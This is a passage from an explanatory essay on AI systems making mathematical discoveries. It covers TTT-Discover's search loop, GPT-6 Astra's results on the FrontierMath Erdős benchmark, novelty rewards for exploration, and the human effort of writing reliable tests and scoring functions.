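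The loop can get so far ahead because it keeps partial progress, as step-by-step marks did in the earlier example of a ten-step answer. If the model has a 1% chance of making the next improvement in any attempt, only about one attempt in 10²⁰ would make ten improvements at once. But a round of 512 attempts has a 99% chance of including the next improvement, so the loop would probably need only about ten rounds, as long as each improvement raises the score by itself.

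A result can be new to mathematics and still lie within a model's effective support, as the minimum overlap problem shows. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1955. If you divide the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets and pair each number in one set with each number in the other, some difference between paired numbers must occur often. The problem is to find how small the count for the most common difference can be, as a fraction of n. TTT-Discover set a new record, but the separate attempts also beat the old one.

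TTT-Discover did not beat the record for the second autocorrelation inequality, and it did not significantly beat the best human entry in another chip-programming competition. The organisers of the first competition found that TTT-Discover's program used much the same strategy as the best human programs but carried it out more thoroughly.

It is also unclear how much the training contributed, because TTT-Discover reused earlier solutions as well. With the same model and number of attempts, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve that did not update the weights did worse than TTT-Discover on all three mathematics problems. However, the AlphaEvolve version's prompts grew so long that many of its answers were cut off, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training.

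### Open problems in mathematics

A program can easily check these records, because each is a number it can recompute from the solution. Most open problems in mathematics require a proof instead. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 such problems, which Thomas Bloom chose from 652 unsolved ones on his website about Erdős's problems. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that lets a computer check every step.

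Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. These are all the problems it solved at least once:

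| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All these attempts cost over $220,000. Others soon solved more of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, a total of 17 had been solved by 29 October 2026, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month.

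These results refute the claim that a model can't reach anything new. All 68 problems were open in August 2026, so Astra had no published solution to copy. But a new proof doesn't have to contain a major new idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. The results therefore don't settle whether a model could invent something like general relativity, the test Misra and Zahavy proposed.

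They also don't show what made Astra better than the other models. OpenAI has not disclosed its full training process, so the improvement could have come from more text, a larger network, worked solutions, rewards or better use of tools. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give Astra's base model the same problems, tools and budget. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, which implies a success rate of at least 61% with 95% confidence, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often Astra's base model would succeed.

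Some of the useful feedback also came during the attempts. Astra could run Lean and other mathematical software as it worked, so it could find and fix mistakes without any change to its weights. It spent 15 hours on problem 74 in the benchmark run and 16 on problem 126.

### Rewarding a model for trying something new

Astra failed at every attempt on most of the problems, and a reward for a correct proof provides no guidance in such cases. One possible remedy is to reward the model for trying something different. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, measure how different an answer is by using the model's own activations. They average the activations in the last layer over the whole answer to get a list of numbers, *h*, and compute

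novelty = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, with Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

The sum runs over the answers already seen, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose *h* has only two numbers, λ is 1, and the model has given three answers at (1, 0). A fourth answer at (1, 0) has a novelty of 0.25, and one at (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. During training, Tuyls and colleagues compare the answers within each group and add a multiple of the novelty score to the usual reward. Even a group of wrong answers then produces an update, which favours the most unusual ones.

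They first tested the measure without training, by generating many answers and checking only a varied selection of them. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this made checking over 50% more efficient on almost every task. Selecting answers this way reduces the number of checks but not the computing time, since the model still has to write all the answers.

Training with the novelty bonus helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solve as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as it did in 256 with ordinary GRPO. The bonus also kept the trained model from falling behind its base model when both had many attempts. The trained model's answers appeared much more novel relative to the base model, though novel answers aren't necessarily correct. These results show that exploration can make a model more reliable while preserving the range of problems it can solve. They are weaker evidence that exploration adds many problems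 the base model could never solve.

More variety does not always lead to a better solution. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a way to make TTT-Discover's attempts more varied. On the minimum overlap problem, the measured diversity of attempts rose from 0.67 to 1.62 bits, but the best score fell very slightly, from 2.6174 to 2.6167.

### The work left to people

All these systems need a test that is reliable, automatic and reasonably quick. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require people to carry out experiments by hand. Even an automatic test may be too slow. If each test took a week, running 25,600 of them one after another would take about 490 years, and running hundreds at once would be expensive.

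Writing a reliable test can be difficult even in mathematics. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from another benchmark because their checking programs could not identify correct solutions reliably enough. Lean avoids most such errors, but it only confirms that a proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended, so Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI system had translated. Lean can also make a solution much longer. An OpenAI model's 18-page proof about distances between points became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

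People also decide what to score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's users typically supply the scoring function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which it set records and advised on how to present them to the system.

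One recent result came partly from people and partly from the loop. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n×n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and nobody knows the exact value of ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. About 60% of the improvement came from the researchers' reformulation of the problem and a new optimisation method. The rest came from AlphaEvolve's refinements to that method.
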